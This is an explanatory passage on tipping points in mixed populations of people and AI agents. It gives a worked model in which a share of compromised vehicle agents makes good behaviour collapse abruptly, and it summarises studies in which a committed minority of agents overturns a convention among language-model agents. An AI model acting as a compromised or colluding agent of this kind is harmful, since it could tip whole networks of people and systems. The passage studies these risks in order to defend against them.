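A population can also change suddenly when its composition changes. In the same model, suppose that a share *c* of the PAIVs are compromised and always have poor models, while all the others start with good ones. The share of good models then settles where gains and losses balance, at the larger solution of

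> 2*x*² − (3 − *c*)*x* + 1 = 0.

This equation has a solution only if *c* is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%. Above that, losses always exceed gains, and the good models disappear.

| Compromised PAIVs | Long-run share with good models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 15% | 80% |
| 17% | 73% |
| 18% | 0% |

Someone who tested this network with 10% and then 15% of PAIVs compromised would see a gradual decline and might expect about 75% when 18% are compromised. A proof for any number of agents wouldn't help either if it assumed a fixed proportion of compromised agents.

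In *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition*, Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey (2022) model a population in which each person or AI agent leans towards one of two options. They influence one another in pairs and in threes, such as two people with one AI agent or two AI agents with one person. For some strengths of influence, an arbitrarily small change in the share of AI agents can tip the whole population between an undecided state and a state in which one option dominates. Jamroga and colleagues cite this work as part of the background to SAI.

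This is a mean-field model, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of influence the researchers chose. It shows that a hybrid population could have such a threshold, but not whether Ana's city would have one or where it would be.

Experiments with language models have found group effects that tests of single agents miss. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in large language model populations*, had groups of 24 to 200 agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents independently picked a name from a list and received a reward if they picked the same one. Agents remembered only their own recent rounds and didn't know they belonged to a group. Even so, whole populations settled on a single name.

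Some names won much more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference for them. The bias arose from interactions between agents, so a test of each agent alone would not have found it. When the researchers added agents that always used a different name, a large enough minority of these could overturn an established convention.

PAIVs could develop a similar bias towards one of several equally good routes. But the naming game rewards agreement, whereas drivers usually benefit from spreading out, so the experiment doesn't show how likely such a bias is in PAIVs.

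Groups of people can tip in the same way. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola and colleagues found that a committed minority of about 25% could change the convention in online groups of people. That figure comes from one type of game, and using it as a safety limit for a network that also contains AI agents would be risky.

A few artificial agents can also improve a human group. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) asked people in networks of 20 to choose colours so that no two neighbours matched. They added three simple bots to some of the networks. When the bots occupied central positions and occasionally chose at random, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6%, because the random choices led people out of arrangements where they had got stuck. A rule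 forbidding the bots to choose a colour that clashed with a neighbour's would have made each bot look better behaved, but it could have removed the benefit to the group.
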